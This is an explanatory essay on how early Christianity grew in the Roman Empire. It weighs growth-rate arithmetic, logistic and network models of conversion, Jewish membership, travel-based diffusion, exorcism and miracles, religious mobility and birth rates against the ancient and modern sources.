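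A constant-rate estimate was always meant to allow for variation. Hopkins notes that the growth rate could have been faster at first and slower later, the reverse, or could have risen and fallen, with losses during persecutions. Ehrman's account follows the first pattern.

### Why the curve has to bend

Growth at 40 per cent per decade can't go on indefinitely. Starting from 6 million Christians in 300, it would produce 32 million in 350, pass the empire's whole population of 60 million shortly before 370 and reach 174 million in 400.

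The simplest correction starts from the way the religion spreads. If Christians win new members through contact with non-Christians, growth depends on how many of both there are. When one person in a hundred is Christian, almost everyone a Christian meets is a possible convert. When half the town is Christian, half of those meetings can't produce one. The logistic equation expresses this:

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

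Here p is the Christian share of the population and r is the yearly rate of growth while the movement is tiny. As long as p is small, (1 − p) is close to 1 and the curve looks like Stark's. As p rises, the growth rate falls, and the share approaches 100 per cent without passing it.

In this model the ratio of Christians to non-Christians grows at a constant rate. Suppose that in 300 there was one Christian for every nine non-Christians. If the ratio grows by 40 per cent per decade, there are 1.4 Christians for every nine non-Christians in 310, so Christians make up 13 per cent of the population. By 350 there are 5.4 for every nine, and by 400 there are 28.9.

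| Year | Constant growth, share of 60 million | Logistic growth, share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 350 | 54 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 400 | 289 per cent | 76 per cent |

The logistic curve has half the empire's population Christian by around 365. Ehrman's estimate of 30 million Christians in 400 would be half the population, which implies that growth slowed earlier or more sharply than the curve shows. The logistic equation assumes that everyone is equally open to persuasion and that Christians and non-Christians mix freely. Neither was true in an empire where most people farmed and most Christians lived in towns, and both errors probably make the curve too high for the late fourth century.

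### Testing the curve

Turchin (2011), in *Toward Cliodynamics*, tested whether religions spread this way by comparing three models. In the "noninteractive" model, people convert at a rate that doesn't depend on how many others have done so. In the "threshold" model, conversion takes off only after converts pass a certain share of the population. In the "autocatalytic" model, which is the logistic one, existing converts speed up further conversion. Each model predicts a curve of a different shape, and data on conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain fitted the logistic curve far better than the other two.

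The first test for Christianity used Bagnall's estimates from Egyptian names. Stark had drawn his curve before he knew of these estimates, so they provided what Turchin calls an out-of-sample test, a check against data not used to build the model. When Turchin fitted the logistic curve to the Egyptian estimates, the result was close to Stark's guess.

Stark's curve agrees loosely with Bagnall's 1982 estimates for Egypt. As a share of 60 million people, the curve gives 4.4 per cent Christian in 274, where Bagnall estimated 2.4. It gives 5 per cent for 278, against his 10.5, and 16 per cent for 313, against his 18. For 318 it gives 19 per cent and Bagnall had 50, though the share can't really have risen from 18 to 50 per cent in five years. Stark's curve also describes the whole empire, and Harnack counted Egypt among the more Christian provinces. If Egypt was ahead of the average, a curve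 that matched it exactly would be too high for the rest of the empire.

Turchin later found a second data set in a German dissertation by R. von Haehling, which lists the pagans and Christians who held high office between 324 and 455. The curve fitted to the Egyptian data predicted 57 per cent of the variance in the Christian share of these officeholders. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, a blog post for general readers, Turchin calls the results "quite amazing".

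The figures for Christian office-holders are weaker evidence of steady growth than they appear. Emperors appointed these officials, and nearly all the emperors in the period were Christians who could favour other Christians. A rising share of Christians in office might reflect their rising share of the population, or it might reflect imperial patronage, and a smooth curve that climbs over the same century will fit either fairly well. The close match between office-holders and Egyptian villagers is odd, since there is no obvious reason why the two groups should have converted on the same schedule.

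Turchin concludes that world religions, once established, gather a momentum that even wars and the collapse of empires did not stop, at least in these cases. But all of these religions had succeeded or were still growing. When a reader asked why some movements keep up high growth rates and others don't, Turchin answered that "nobody yet knows". The logistic equation describes the growth of a religion that eventually converts nearly everyone, but it can't be used to predict which religions will do so.

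### Schor's comparison of models

If several mechanisms can produce the same totals, a good fit doesn't show which one was at work. The historian Adam Schor examined this problem in *Conversion by the numbers* (2009), which compares scholars' models of Christian growth. History News Network's *Historian Adam Schor dives into Christianity's early days* reports his results for two of these models, both for the year 350 and with a total population of no more than 50 million.

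In the "mission" model, conversions depend on the number of leading clergy and holy people. If each of them wins a fixed number of converts a year, growth depends on how fast the church produces clergy, and it accelerates only slowly. Small changes in the assumed number of converts per holy person can put the estimated number of Christians in 350 anywhere from 5.47 to 15.8 million, or 11 to 32 per cent of the population. In the "values" model, Christian morals lead to larger families and attract admirers, so growth is exponential, and the estimate ranges from 3.5 to 34 million, or 7 to 68 per cent.

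The logistic figure of 37 per cent for 350 is higher than the mission model allows and near the middle of the values model's range. This is only weak support for the values model, because its range is so wide that almost any figure would fall inside it. *The amazing growth of the early church*, a later article that starts from Schor, discusses five models, adding social reaction, networks and institutions to the two above. The additional models don't help unless someone finds evidence that can distinguish between them.

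Schor also makes two criticisms that are more fundamental than the width of the ranges. The first is that the models oversimplify social conditions, because they apply a single conversion rate to a slave in Rome, a farmer in Gaul and a town councillor in Asia Minor, and to the years of Decius's persecution as well as the quiet decades around it. The second, similar to Rebillard's complaint about the totals, is that the models start from Christianity's eventual success and work backwards. A historian writing in 250, with the same data and no knowledge of Constantine, could have fitted a curve that levelled off at 3 per cent. Schor nonetheless thinks that each approach may teach historians something, even though none "truly counts early Christians".

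### What the arithmetic establishes

Despite these objections, Stark's calculation still shows that Christianity could have reached 6 million people without divine intervention or mass conversions. Ehrman observes that most scholars had explained the growth by one or the other, with mass conversion meaning that a preacher won hundreds of people at a time. Acts has some 8,000 Jews in Jerusalem converting within a couple of months. In Stark's calculation, it is enough for every ten Christians to add four people to the church between them in ten years, and most members need never convert anyone. Crowds may still have converted on occasion.

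Most of the increase very likely came late. On Stark's curve the church gained 400 people in the 40s and 1.8 million in the 290s, and growth since 200 accounts for 97 per cent of its membership in 300. Ehrman's lower totals give about 95 per cent. On a logistic curve the largest gain comes later still, around 5 million people in the 360s.

The arithmetic makes the persistence of this growth harder to explain. Changing the starting and final numbers barely affects the required rate, but small changes in the rate greatly change the outcome. At 30 per cent per decade, 1,000 Christians in the year 40 would have become about 920,000 in 300, or 1.5 per cent of the empire's population. At 50 per cent they would have become 38 million. Many small, enthusiastic groups must have grown by 40 per cent per decade for a while, but an average close to that over twenty-six decades is much rarer. It means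 that each generation of Christians, most of whom had never met an apostle or a famous preacher, kept bringing in new people at about the same pace as the last.

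## How did the religion pass from person to person?

The most influential answer is that Christianity spread along ties people already had, to relatives, housemates, workmates and friends. According to the network theory of conversion, people join a religious group when their ties to its members outweigh their ties to outsiders. They usually come to like the members first and accept the doctrine later. Astral Codex Ten expresses the idea as the ratio of friends inside the group to friends outside it. A newcomer to a city who knows three members and nobody else is much more likely to convert than someone with three friends in the group and thirty outside it. The theory would also help explain how Christianity kept growing at a similar pace from one generation to the next, since every convert had relatives and workmates who did not yet belong.

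### The modern studies

The theory comes from fieldwork on the American West Coast. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied a small group that expected God to restore the world by 1967. They disguised its name, but it was an early American branch of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The group's missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, arrived in 1959, and by mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark observed it for more than a year and interviewed converts, their families and interested people who never joined.

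Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion "was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The first converts joined through people they knew. Miss Lee befriended a housewife, then the woman's two neighbours joined, then the husband of one neighbour, then his friend from work. Miss Lee recalled that when she had joined in Korea, she was happy among the members but could not yet accept their message intellectually. A newly married student had grown close to two members, but his wife was uneasy at the meetings, and he left in tears, still thinking that the message was probably true.

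Their full model had seven conditions. A convert had to be under lasting strain, be used to solving problems in religious terms, be searching for a faith and have reached a turning point in life. The convert then had to form a bond with a member and have no outside ties strong enough to prevent the conversion. The seventh condition was daily contact with members, which turned a person who only professed belief into an active worker. Stark's 1996 book keeps the conditions about personal ties and drops most of the others. In 1965 he thought a convert had to be searching for a faith, but by 1996 he thought searching had little to do with conversion.

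Stark and William Bainbridge later found apparent confirmation in Mormon records. According to *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), door-to-door calls led to a conversion 0.1 per cent of the time, referrals 7 to 8 per cent, and meetings in a Mormon friend's home close to 50 per cent. Mormon instructions told members to make friends first and discuss religion only later.

The five-hundredfold gap exaggerates the power of friendship. In *The Basis of Mormon Success*, Stark observes that missionaries often meet people whom Mormon friends or relatives have already made seriously interested. A doorstep call usually comes at the start of the process and a meeting in a friend's home near the end. Cold calls can also bring in many people if missionaries make enough of them, since 10,000 calls yield as many converts as twenty home meetings. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks,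 and Conversion* (2022) reports that, of 166 early Mormons at Kirtland, Ohio, whose first contact with the church is recorded, about 47 per cent had heard of it through missionaries or church materials, though some of them may already have known members.

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that had come to America from Japan. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and they analysed 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper. Existing ties had brought in 82 per cent of these members, which supports the network theory. But only 22 per cent had been seekers, and members didn't have to loosen their ties to outsiders. Those ties often grew stronger, because the movement told members to blame themselves for their quarrels and to treat everyone they knew as a possible recruit. Most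 members recalled personal problems before joining, but most people can recall such problems, and converts tend to reinterpret their past.

Snow and Phillips thought outside ties mattered more in the Unification Church than in Nichiren Shoshu, because Unification Church members lived together and the public found them strange. Early Christians lived at home and worked beside pagans, much as Nichiren Shoshu members lived and worked among non-members. But many of their neighbours distrusted them, and in that respect they resembled the Unification Church.

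Later studies supported only part of the model. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies and rejected several of the conditions, but not the bond with members or the intensive contact. Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, presents data from new religions in which social networks were not always the main route of first contact, and the main route changed as a movement developed. Lofland at first called the model universal, but according to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, he later said he had never meant it for wider use. Applying it to Roman Christians is therefore a conjecture that needs support from ancient sources.

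### Households, workshops and travellers

In Acts, several people convert with their whole households, including Lydia, a dealer in purple cloth at Philippi, the jailer of the same town, and Crispus, the head of a synagogue in Corinth. Acts is unreliable on numbers, but Paul confirms the pattern when he mentions baptising the household of Stephanas at Corinth. A household of six converting every two or three years would have accounted for all the net growth of a congregation of seventy. The slaves and children in these households may have had little say, so the conversions may have involved less persuasion than the totals suggest.

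Wives and slaves also joined without the head of the house. In Romans 16, Paul greets Christians in the households of Aristobulus and Narcissus but does not greet either man, probably because neither was a Christian. The First Letter of Peter advises wives to win over unbelieving husbands by their conduct, without argument. Paul tells Christians to stay with an unbelieving spouse who is willing to live with them. Neither writer would have needed to give this advice if households had always converted together. Following it also kept Christians in contact with outsiders who might join.

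Celsus complained that wool-workers, cobblers and laundry workers spread Christianity by talking to women and children in private houses, out of the hearing of fathers and schoolmasters. He meant this as an insult and may have exaggerated. But Acts also connects the religion with workshops. In its account, Paul lodged in Corinth with Aquila and Priscilla, a Jewish couple, because they shared his trade of tentmaking.

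Craftsmen and traders also moved around. Paul had not yet visited Rome when he wrote to its Christians in the late 50s, but he greeted more than two dozen people there, including Aquila and Priscilla, who had been in Corinth, and Epaenetus, his first convert in the province of Asia. He wanted the Roman Christians' support, so he had reason to name everyone he could, and he may have known some only by reputation. Still, several had clearly brought their faith from elsewhere. More than a century later, the Christians killed at Lyon in Gaul included a man from Pergamum and a doctor from Phrygia, both in Asia Minor.

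Perpetua's case shows these ties breaking. In her prison account, her father begs her to give up her faith for the sake of his grey hair and her baby son, and she refuses. She writes that he alone in her family would not be glad of her death. But one of her brothers was also preparing for baptism, and the authorities had arrested her with other converts, two of them slaves. A supporter of the network theory can say that her ties to Christians outweighed her ties to her father and child. But we can judge the strength of those ties only by what she chose, and the theory would have fitted the opposite choice equally well. It therefore explains little about her decision, though it works better as a claim about many people.

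### How many Jews joined?

If religions spread through existing social ties, the first Christians should have recruited mainly other Jews. Stark argued in his 1996 book that the mission to the Jews probably succeeded. Jewish communities lived in many cities outside Palestine, and travelling missionaries could expect to find relatives, lodging and an audience there. Greek-speaking Jews could also become Christians without giving up their scriptures or their one God. There were also enough Jews to supply the converts. If they numbered six million, a common estimate, the total number of Christians on Stark's curve for 250 would have equalled about a fifth of the Jewish population.

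In *How many Jews became Christians in the first century?*, Sim (2005) disagrees. He estimates that the movement never had more than about 1,000 Jewish members in the first century, or about one Jew in 6,000. He calls his figures speculative.

| Year | Jewish Christians | Gentile (non-Jewish) Christians |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 | 800 | 500 |
| 60 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 70 | 400 | 2,500 |
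| 100 | 400 | 7,130 |

In Sim's account, the church in Jerusalem began with about 120 people and never had more than 500. It lost perhaps half its members in the 30s, when opponents drove out the Greek speakers, and it ended when the Romans destroyed the city in 70. The exiled Greek speakers started churches elsewhere and recruited Gentiles, which Sim doubts they would have done if preaching to Jews had gone well.

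The best evidence for Sim's view is in Paul's letters. Paul describes his converts in Thessalonica, Corinth and Galatia as former worshippers of idols, and in Romans he grieves that most Jews have refused the message. The Jewish historian Josephus wrote at length about Jerusalem before and during the war of 66 to 70 without mentioning any large body of Christians there. This evidence is stronger against the tens of thousands of Jewish Christians in Acts than it is for a ceiling of 1,000. Paul saw himself as a missionary to Gentiles, so his letters contain little about Jews who joined through other people, for example in Alexandria. Sim and Stark give the same total number of Christians for the year 100 and disagree only about how many of them were Jews.

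Sim has the better case for the first century, but his study ends in AD 100, when almost all the growth on Stark's curve was still to come. Stark thought that Jews kept joining for several centuries after that, though there is little direct evidence for or against this.

Synagogues could still have helped Christianity spread even if few Jews joined. Acts places Gentiles who admired Judaism, often called God-fearers, in the audiences at Paul's synagogue sermons. They already knew the Jewish scriptures, and joining a church that did not require circumcision or the full Jewish law would have been easier for them than for most pagans. But Jews had the closest ties to the first Christians, and on Sim's figures nearly all of them did not join. He attributes this to the Christian message, because a crucified Messiah did not match what Jews expected and few would accept that the law of Moses no longer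 applied.

### Roads, sea routes and city size

Fousek, Kaše and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial constraints on the diffusion of religious innovations*, asked how far the cost of travel and the size of cities could explain where Christianity arrived first. They took the recorded Christian congregations from a 1958 atlas (54 by the year 100, 111 by 200 and 594 by 304, though a note on their data file gives slightly different counts). They matched each one to the nearest site in ORBIS, a computer model of 648 Roman sites and the roads, rivers and sea routes between them.

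To estimate contact between two cities they used a "gravity" formula, so called because it resembles the formula for the pull between two masses:

contact ∝ √(N₁ × N₂) / cost²

N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, and cost is the expense of travelling between them. Suppose people can travel from one city to either a city of 1,000,000 people at a cost of 10 or a town of 5,000 at a cost of 3. The starting city's population affects both results equally, so it can be left out. The large city scores √1,000,000 / 10² = 10, and the town scores √5,000 / 3² = 7.9. The large city attracts slightly more contact although it costs over three times as much to reach. A religion could therefore arrive in Rome before it reached many small towns near Jerusalem.

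Fousek and colleagues then converted contact into an "effective distance", 1 − log p, where p is the share of a city's outgoing contact that goes to a given neighbour. If the invented city has only those two neighbours, 56 per cent of its contact goes to the large city and 44 per cent to the town. With natural logarithms, the effective distances are 1.58 and 1.82, so the large city is "closer". The most likely path from Jerusalem to any other city is the route with the shortest total effective distance. A congregation founded in Antioch or Rome can then become a new centre from which the religion spreads.

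Across 135 cities, the correlation between effective distance from Jerusalem and the date of the first recorded congregation was 0.43. A value of 1 would mean congregations appeared in exactly the predicted order, and 0 would mean no relation, so the model predicts the general order, with many exceptions. Some cities at a short effective distance got congregations much later than others equally close. The model also predicts far more early congregations in Egypt and around Carthage than the sources record. Gaps in the evidence might explain this for Carthage, but they are unlikely to explain it for Egypt, the best-documented province.

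The model stops fitting the evidence in the third century. Cities first recorded in that century as having congregations were no farther from Jerusalem, in effective distance, than those first recorded in the second, although the number of known congregations rose more than fivefold. Fousek and colleagues suggest that Christianity had reached a critical mass by about 200, or that the wars and epidemics of the third century turned people toward new beliefs. Better records could also explain part of the increase. For example, we have minutes of African synods from the 250s but nothing comparable from the second century.

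The result is also weaker for the first two centuries because Christian writers were more likely to mention a congregation in a large port than one in a remote town. Even if congregations had sprung up at random, big, well-connected cities would probably still appear first in the surviving texts.

### Christians in the countryside

The recorded congregations are far too few to account for the usual estimates of how many Christians there were. Stark's growth curve implies about 140 Christians per recorded congregation in AD 100, which is plausible, but about 1,900 in 200 and 10,000 in 300. A converted house such as the one at Dura-Europos held about seventy people. Big cities had several congregations, and some of the unrecorded ones were probably in villages.

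In a 2017 book subtitled *Dismantling the Urban Thesis*, Thomas Robinson challenged the belief that the early Christians were mainly townspeople. By the usual estimates, 9 million of the empire's 60 million people (15 per cent) lived in towns, and there were 6 million Christians in the year 300. If all these Christians had lived in towns, two out of three townspeople would have been Christian, which hardly anyone believes. With Ehrman's lower total of 2.5 to 3.5 million Christians, the share would still be 28 to 39 per cent. Either there were fewer Christians than historians usually assume, or many of them lived in the countryside. Pliny's remark about the countryside, if reliable, supports Robinson.

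The arithmetic can't show which of these is true. Fousek and colleagues accept that there may have been many rural Christians but think cities were probably the centres of Christian life and communication. Villagers went to town to sell produce, pay rent and look for work, so the religion could have reached them through contacts there. That would fit the network theory, but very little evidence survives of how villagers converted.

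Worshippers of Isis and Mithras also had families, workmates and trading partners, so having these ties can't explain why Christianity outgrew the other cults. The difference could lie in how members used their ties, or in what they asked of recruits. Times and Seasons cites research on organisations which found that members with many outside friends have more people to recruit but are also more likely to leave. Christians who mixed only with other Christians would have run out of people to convert, while those who dined with pagan friends had to keep refusing invitations to sacrifice.

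## Did miracles, preaching or doctrine win converts?

Many historians explain Christian growth less by social ties than by what Christians offered, in this world and the next.

### The main explanations

In *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Gibbon named five causes of Christianity's growth. The first was the Christians' "intolerant zeal", which they had inherited from the Jews without the Jewish customs that kept outsiders away. The others were their promise of a future life, the miracles people credited to them, their strict morals and their disciplined organisation. He called these "secondary" causes and named God as the primary one. The Encyclopaedia Britannica objected in 1815 that people so intolerant would have refused to mix with anyone they hoped to convert. Gibbon had already partly answered this, since he thought every convert felt bound to pass the faith on to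 friends and relations.

Harnack thought the Christian message suited the age. People blamed demons for illness and madness, and in his account the fear of them spread from the lower classes to the upper in the second century. He believed that the old religions were fading and that individuals felt free but alone with their fears. Christians claimed they could drive the demons out.

Arthur Darby Nock's *Conversion* (1933) defined conversion as a turning of the soul, in which a person deliberately leaves indifference or an older piety, aware that the old way was wrong and the new one is right. He contrasted this with "adhesion", in which people add a new god to those they already worship. On this definition, historians must explain why people gave up their old gods as well as why they accepted a new one. Argument alone would rarely have been enough. Wursten's *Nock's Conversion* quotes a passage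 in which Nock says that pagan worship rested on emotion and that reason could not easily refute it.

The classicist E. R. Dodds gave a more psychological account in *Pagan and Christian in an age of anxiety*, a book based on his 1963 lectures. He saw the years from Marcus Aurelius, who became emperor in 161, to Constantine as a time of moral and material insecurity. According to Morgan's *Pagans and Christians* (2019), he gave four reasons for Christian success: Christians were sure that they alone were right, their churches accepted everyone, they had the most hopeful view of the afterlife and, above all, their communities supported their members. Morgan objects that Dodds treated a few unusual intellectuals as representative of a whole society. Anxiety also doesn't explain why worried people chose Christ over the gods they already had. Browning, in *Early Christianity*, reports that pagan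 oracles in the Greek world "flourished as never before", which fits poorly with both Dodds's and Harnack's accounts.

Ramsay MacMullen defined conversion much less strictly than Nock did. In *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984), he argued that most converts knew little doctrine and were won over by exorcisms and other wonders, which convinced them that the Christian God was stronger than other gods. His earlier article "Constantine and the Miraculous" (1968) had pointed to "bridges of thought" between paganism and Christianity. Someone who already believed that gods healed the sick and sent visions could be impressed by a Christian healer without adopting a new picture of the world.

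### Exorcism and healing

The earliest evidence for wonders comes from Paul, who told the Christians of Rome that he had won Gentiles by word and deed, with the power of signs and wonders, but didn't describe any of them. Exorcism, the expulsion of a demon by prayer or command, appears later. Harnack notes that neither Paul's letters nor Pliny's mention exorcists, while Christian writing from Justin onwards is full of them. Justin, who taught in Rome in the middle of the second century, wrote that Christians there had healed many possessed people whom other exorcists and sellers of drugs had failed to cure. Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon a generation later, claimed that people freed from demons often believed and joined the church. By 251 the church at Rome was supporting fifty-two exorcists, readers and doorkeepers in total.

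Tertullian went furthest, inviting Roman magistrates to bring a possessed person into court, where any Christian would make the spirit confess that it was a demon and not a god. If the spirit refused, they could kill the Christian on the spot. He added that such confessions usually made people Christians. Harnack remarks that Tertullian's "talk is too large", and there is no record of a magistrate accepting the offer. Irenaeus believed that Christians had raised the dead. But when a Greek friend promised Theophilus, bishop of Antioch around 180, that he would convert if he was shown one such person, Theophilus declined. Gibbon called the request a "fair and reasonable challenge".

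These writers all had a case to make, so the most useful witness is Celsus, who was hostile to Christianity. He accepted that Christians drove out demons but said they did it by invoking the names of other demons. He compared them to performers trained in Egypt who drove out demons in the market-place for a few pence. Origen answered that Christian exorcists were mostly uneducated people who used plain prayers, and that Jesus had worked wonders for the good of others. Since neither man doubted that exorcism worked, it was probably a familiar part of Christian life. Celsus's comparison also means that Christians had plenty of competitors. The jurist Ulpian, a contemporary of Tertullian, thought it necessary to rule that exorcists were not physicians, even though some people insisted that exorcists had helped them.

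Augustine gives the fullest evidence for healing, but it is late. Around 390 he thought miracles like those of the apostles had ceased. By the 420s he had changed his mind, and the last book of his *City of God* describes cures in North Africa, many of them at shrines of the martyr Stephen. At Hippo, where he was bishop, people had produced nearly seventy written accounts in less than two years. He had them read aloud in church because he found that news of a cure hardly spread, even within one town, which suggests that even a celebrated miracle needed someone to publicise it. These cures came some thirty years after the emperors had banned sacrifice, so they can't explain the growth before Constantine.

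### Why stories of wonders could persuade

Ehrman, in *How Could Christian Miracles Convert the Empire If Miracles Don't Happen*, argues that miracles converted the empire, although he is an atheist who believes none of them occurred. Both can be true because a convert needed only to believe the story. If the Christians of a town prayed over a hundred sick people, and sixty would have recovered anyway, those sixty would be grateful and could truthfully say that they had been ill, received prayers and got better. Some of the other forty would have died, and the rest would have had less to tell.

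Exorcism could also bring real relief, though nobody knows how long the cures lasted. Harnack observed that if a priest preached about one case of possession, a second and a third were likely to follow, and that a convincing exorcist could then cure them. Tertullian reports that a woman in his church saw a vision of a soul just after he had preached about the soul, and he apparently didn't suspect that the sermon had prompted it. Harnack accepted that Christianity sometimes caused the condition it cured, but he thought the condition usually existed already.

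Other gods healed people too. The sick slept in the temples of Asclepius, the god of medicine, and set up inscriptions to thank him. But a man who believed that Asclepius had cured him had no reason to stop sacrificing to Apollo. Christians interpreted wonders differently. Tertullian taught that the beings whom pagans worshipped were demons who fed on the smoke and blood of sacrifices. He said they made people ill, then stopped and took credit for the recovery. For anyone who accepted this, an exorcism in the name of Jesus discredited all the gods, and even a cure by Asclepius was evidence of a demon's deception.

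In *Biographical Accounts of Early Christian Miracles Based on Eyewitnesses*, Ehrman retells a story about Gregory the Wonderworker, a third-century bishop in northern Asia Minor. Gregory spent a night praying in a temple, and its demons told the custodian that they could no longer enter. The custodian was furious and demanded proof of Gregory's power. Gregory wrote a note giving Satan permission to enter, and the custodian could sacrifice again only when the note lay on the altar. The story comes from Gregory of Nyssa, who wrote about a century later. He also claims that the Wonderworker found seventeen Christians in his city and left only seventeen pagans, which is too neat to be true. The story is poor evidence for what happened in the 240s, but better evidence for what fourth-century Christians thought would convince a pagan.

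### Preaching and the written defences

In Acts, crowds convert after hearing the apostles, but hardly any missionaries from the generations after Paul are known by name. Ehrman, in *Was Christianity a Missionary Religion with No Missionaries*, calls this one of the oddities of early Christianity. Robin Lane Fox, in *Pagans and Christians* (1986), also found little public preaching after the apostles. Hinson, in *Ordinary Saints at First Church*, thinks typical converts first encountered Christianity through everyday contact.

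Some Christians preached in public. Origen says that a few travelled through cities, villages and farms looking for converts. Celsus sneers at Christians who performed in market-places for boys, slaves and fools and avoided educated men. But drawing a crowd was risky when any neighbour could denounce a Christian to the governor, and most teaching took place inside the churches. One early church manual, usually dated to the third century, sets three years of instruction before baptism, and people willing to do that were already well on the way to joining.

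Christians also wrote defences of their religion, known as apologies. Justin addressed one to the emperor Antoninus Pius, and Tertullian addressed his to provincial governors. There is no good evidence that an apology ever persuaded an emperor, and most readers were probably Christians who wanted answers for their neighbours. *The Christian Attack on Greco Roman Culture ca. 135 to 235* (2014) suggests that the writers nominally addressed Greeks, most of whom were content with their gods, but hoped to win over the much larger non-Greek public. Celsus, a pagan, read them attentively and said that one Christian dialogue deserved pity and hatred more than laughter.

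Exorcism probably spread the message further than these books did. Justin's account suggests exorcists named Jesus as the Son of God, born of a virgin, crucified and risen. Origen says exorcists told stories of Jesus' life as they spoke his name. Bystanders therefore heard an outline of Christian belief while watching what looked like proof of it.

### Judgement, resurrection and one God

Few early Christians could have studied doctrine in writing. Hopkins suggests that for a century after Jesus' death, Christianity as a body of ideas belonged at any one time to a few dozen literate men, perhaps rising to two hundred. Some of these men joined because of ideas. Justin says he tried several schools of philosophy before an old man he met by the sea directed him to the Hebrew prophets. His pupil Tatian says that reading the Jewish scriptures persuaded him. Both became teachers and writers, and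 such converts were the most likely to say that a book had persuaded them.

Most people would have heard a simpler version, in which one God would raise the dead and judge everyone. Gibbon thought fear accounted for many of the conversions. The threat of eternal torture was new to pagans, and their priests had no protection to offer against it. Anyone who began to suspect that Christianity might be true would see joining as "the safest and most prudent" course. But the threat would move only someone who already half believed it, since most people ignore the hell of a religion they think absurd. Gibbon himself says that pagans prayed for happiness in this life and cared little about the next, so Christians had to create the fear before they could relieve it. Something else, perhaps a cure or a friend's confidence, had to make the threat believable.

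Celsus's complaints show which doctrines struck an educated outsider. He found the resurrection of the body disgusting, a hope fit for worms. He had less trouble with one supreme God, because many philosophers believed in one, but he thought Christians insulted the lesser gods. He also thought Christian ethics were nothing new, but he was offended by the people Christians recruited. Other cults, he wrote, invited people with clean hands to their mysteries, while Christians invited sinners, children and the foolish. Origen replied that doctors go to the sick and that Christians tested candidates before admitting them.

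If Celsus was right on both points, Christians were teaching roughly the philosophers' ethics to people no philosopher would have taken as pupils. His contemporary Galen, a physician with no stake in the quarrel, similarly wrote that Christians drew their faith from parables, yet some of them matched real philosophers in self-control and contempt for death. Celsus also complained that Christians told people to believe without asking questions. Origen partly conceded this, saying that most people had no time for philosophy and that simple faith made them better. Gibbon adds that baptism promised a fresh start to people who had committed serious crimes, for which the temples offered no expiation.

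### Religious mobility

All these explanations assume that people converted, which Rebillard disputes. According to the review of *The triumph of Christianity redescribed* already cited, he argues that historians have emphasised preaching and teaching to explain how Christianity spread because they share the Christians' own point of view. He proposes replacing the idea of conversion with "religious mobility". In the publisher's summary of the book, people tried out Christian signs and practices, kept some, dropped others and mixed them with what they already did. In *Butinage*, Gez, Droz and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about religious practice in general, which they describe using the French word for a bee's foraging.

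Harnack found that Jewish and pagan exorcists soon added the name of Jesus to their spells, so some people who believed in its power saw no need to join a church. Hopkins thinks polytheists commonly turned to an unfamiliar god in a crisis or because it was fashionable. A mother who took her sick son to a Christian exorcist could have sacrificed to Asclepius the next day.

Rebillard also divides the "triumph" into several developments that need separate explanations. *The triumph of Christianity redescribed* lists the rise of Christian experts to political power, general acceptance that the Christian account of the divine was a real option, and the everyday use of Christian signs. Miracles could easily have spread the last two without anyone undergoing an inner conversion.

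Rebillard's proposal explains the spread of signs better than the growth of churches. In Nock's terms, he is describing adhesion, which Christian leaders refused to accept as enough. Some people, including Perpetua, clearly did break with their old religion, and the church at Rome had enough committed members to support its clergy and its poor. If most people around such churches came and went, historians still have to explain how the churches kept enough of them to grow.

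### What evidence could decide between them

A friend's story about a cure could make someone fear judgement and attend a meeting, so miracles, doctrine and preaching could easily have worked together. Historians would need evidence like that in the middle column below to tell which usually came first.

| First cause | What records would show | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Wonders | Converts concentrated among the healed, their families and towns with a famous healer | General claims, almost without names |
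| Preaching | Growth along preachers' routes, including among strangers | Good evidence for Paul, little for later |
| Doctrine | Converts who knew the teaching before they had Christian friends | A few accounts by educated men |
| Belonging | Converts who joined through family or work while their beliefs were still vague | Household conversions and Paul's greetings |
| Mobility | The same people using Christian and pagan rites for years | Charms and ambiguous tombstones, mostly undated or late |

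Conversion stories can't settle the order of events, because the people who wrote them already knew the outcome. Snow and Phillips found that modern converts reinterpret their pasts, and Justin had just as much reason to reinterpret his. Lofland and Stark could observe people before they joined, as well as people who never joined, but nobody left comparable notes on a Roman congregation.

Comparing Christians with rival groups would help show whether wonders or a sense of belonging won more converts. Irenaeus says that the followers of Simon and Carpocrates, whom he considered heretics, also claimed to work wonders, though he calls their feats fraudulent. If such groups had similar wonders but looser communities and grew more slowly, that would suggest belonging mattered more. If they grew just as fast until bishops or emperors suppressed them, wonders would look more important. But the surviving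 accounts come mainly from their enemies, who did not record their numbers. Letters written by an Egyptian family before 250 might show whether a cure, a sermon or new friends came first in their conversion, and would be better evidence than further claims by Tertullian.

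## How much did births and survival in epidemics add?

A religious group can grow without converting anyone if its births exceed its deaths. It can also grow as a share of the population if its members are more likely than others to survive epidemics. Stark argued that both contributed greatly to the rise of Christianity. Any growth they explain did not require conversion by friends, exorcists or preachers.

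### Births and conversions in the growth rate

Hopkins suggests a simple split. He argues that natural increase (births minus deaths) in a pre-industrial population was unlikely to stay above about 1 per cent a year for long. Stark's growth curve needs 3.4 per cent a year. Births could therefore have supplied about 1 per cent, and converts had to supply the other 2.4. Compounded over 260 years, the rates give these totals:

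| Source of growth | Yearly rate | 1,000 people in 40 become, by 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Births minus deaths only | 1 per cent | 13,000 |
| Converts only | 2.4 per cent | 476,000 |
| Both | 3.4 per cent | 6.3 million |

With births alone, Christians would have made up only about 0.02 per cent of the empire, so most of the growth had to come from conversion. But without births the final total would be one-thirteenth as large, because converts would add no children to the next generation. Under Hopkins's split between conversion and births, in a congregation of seventy, converts outnumber people leaving the faith by one or two a year, and births exceed deaths by one about every seventeen months.

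Hopkins compares the movement to a colony that keeps receiving young immigrants. Converts to new religions tend to be young adults, who have higher birth rates and lower death rates than a population of all ages, so Christians could have grown through births even if they lived exactly as their neighbours did. This only works if the children stay Christian and young converts keep joining. Without new converts, the group ages and its advantage in births fades.

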